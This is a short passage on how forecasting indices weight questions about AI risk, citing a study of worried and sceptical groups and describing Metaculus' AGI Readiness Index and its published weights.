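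The same happens with AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people who were worried about AI with sceptics, and found that the two groups mostly considered different questions informative. The worried group cared most about research on keeping AI under control, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. An index with a single set of weights must either favour one group or use a compromise that neither believes.

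Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* uses a single set of weights for eight questions about how well society will have prepared for AGI. Participants in a November 2024 workshop imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030, proposed questions about the world just before then, and narrowed them down to eight. Metaculus publishes the weights and invites readers to dispute them. It also lists the individual questions, so readers who disagree can keep the forecasts and apply their own weights.
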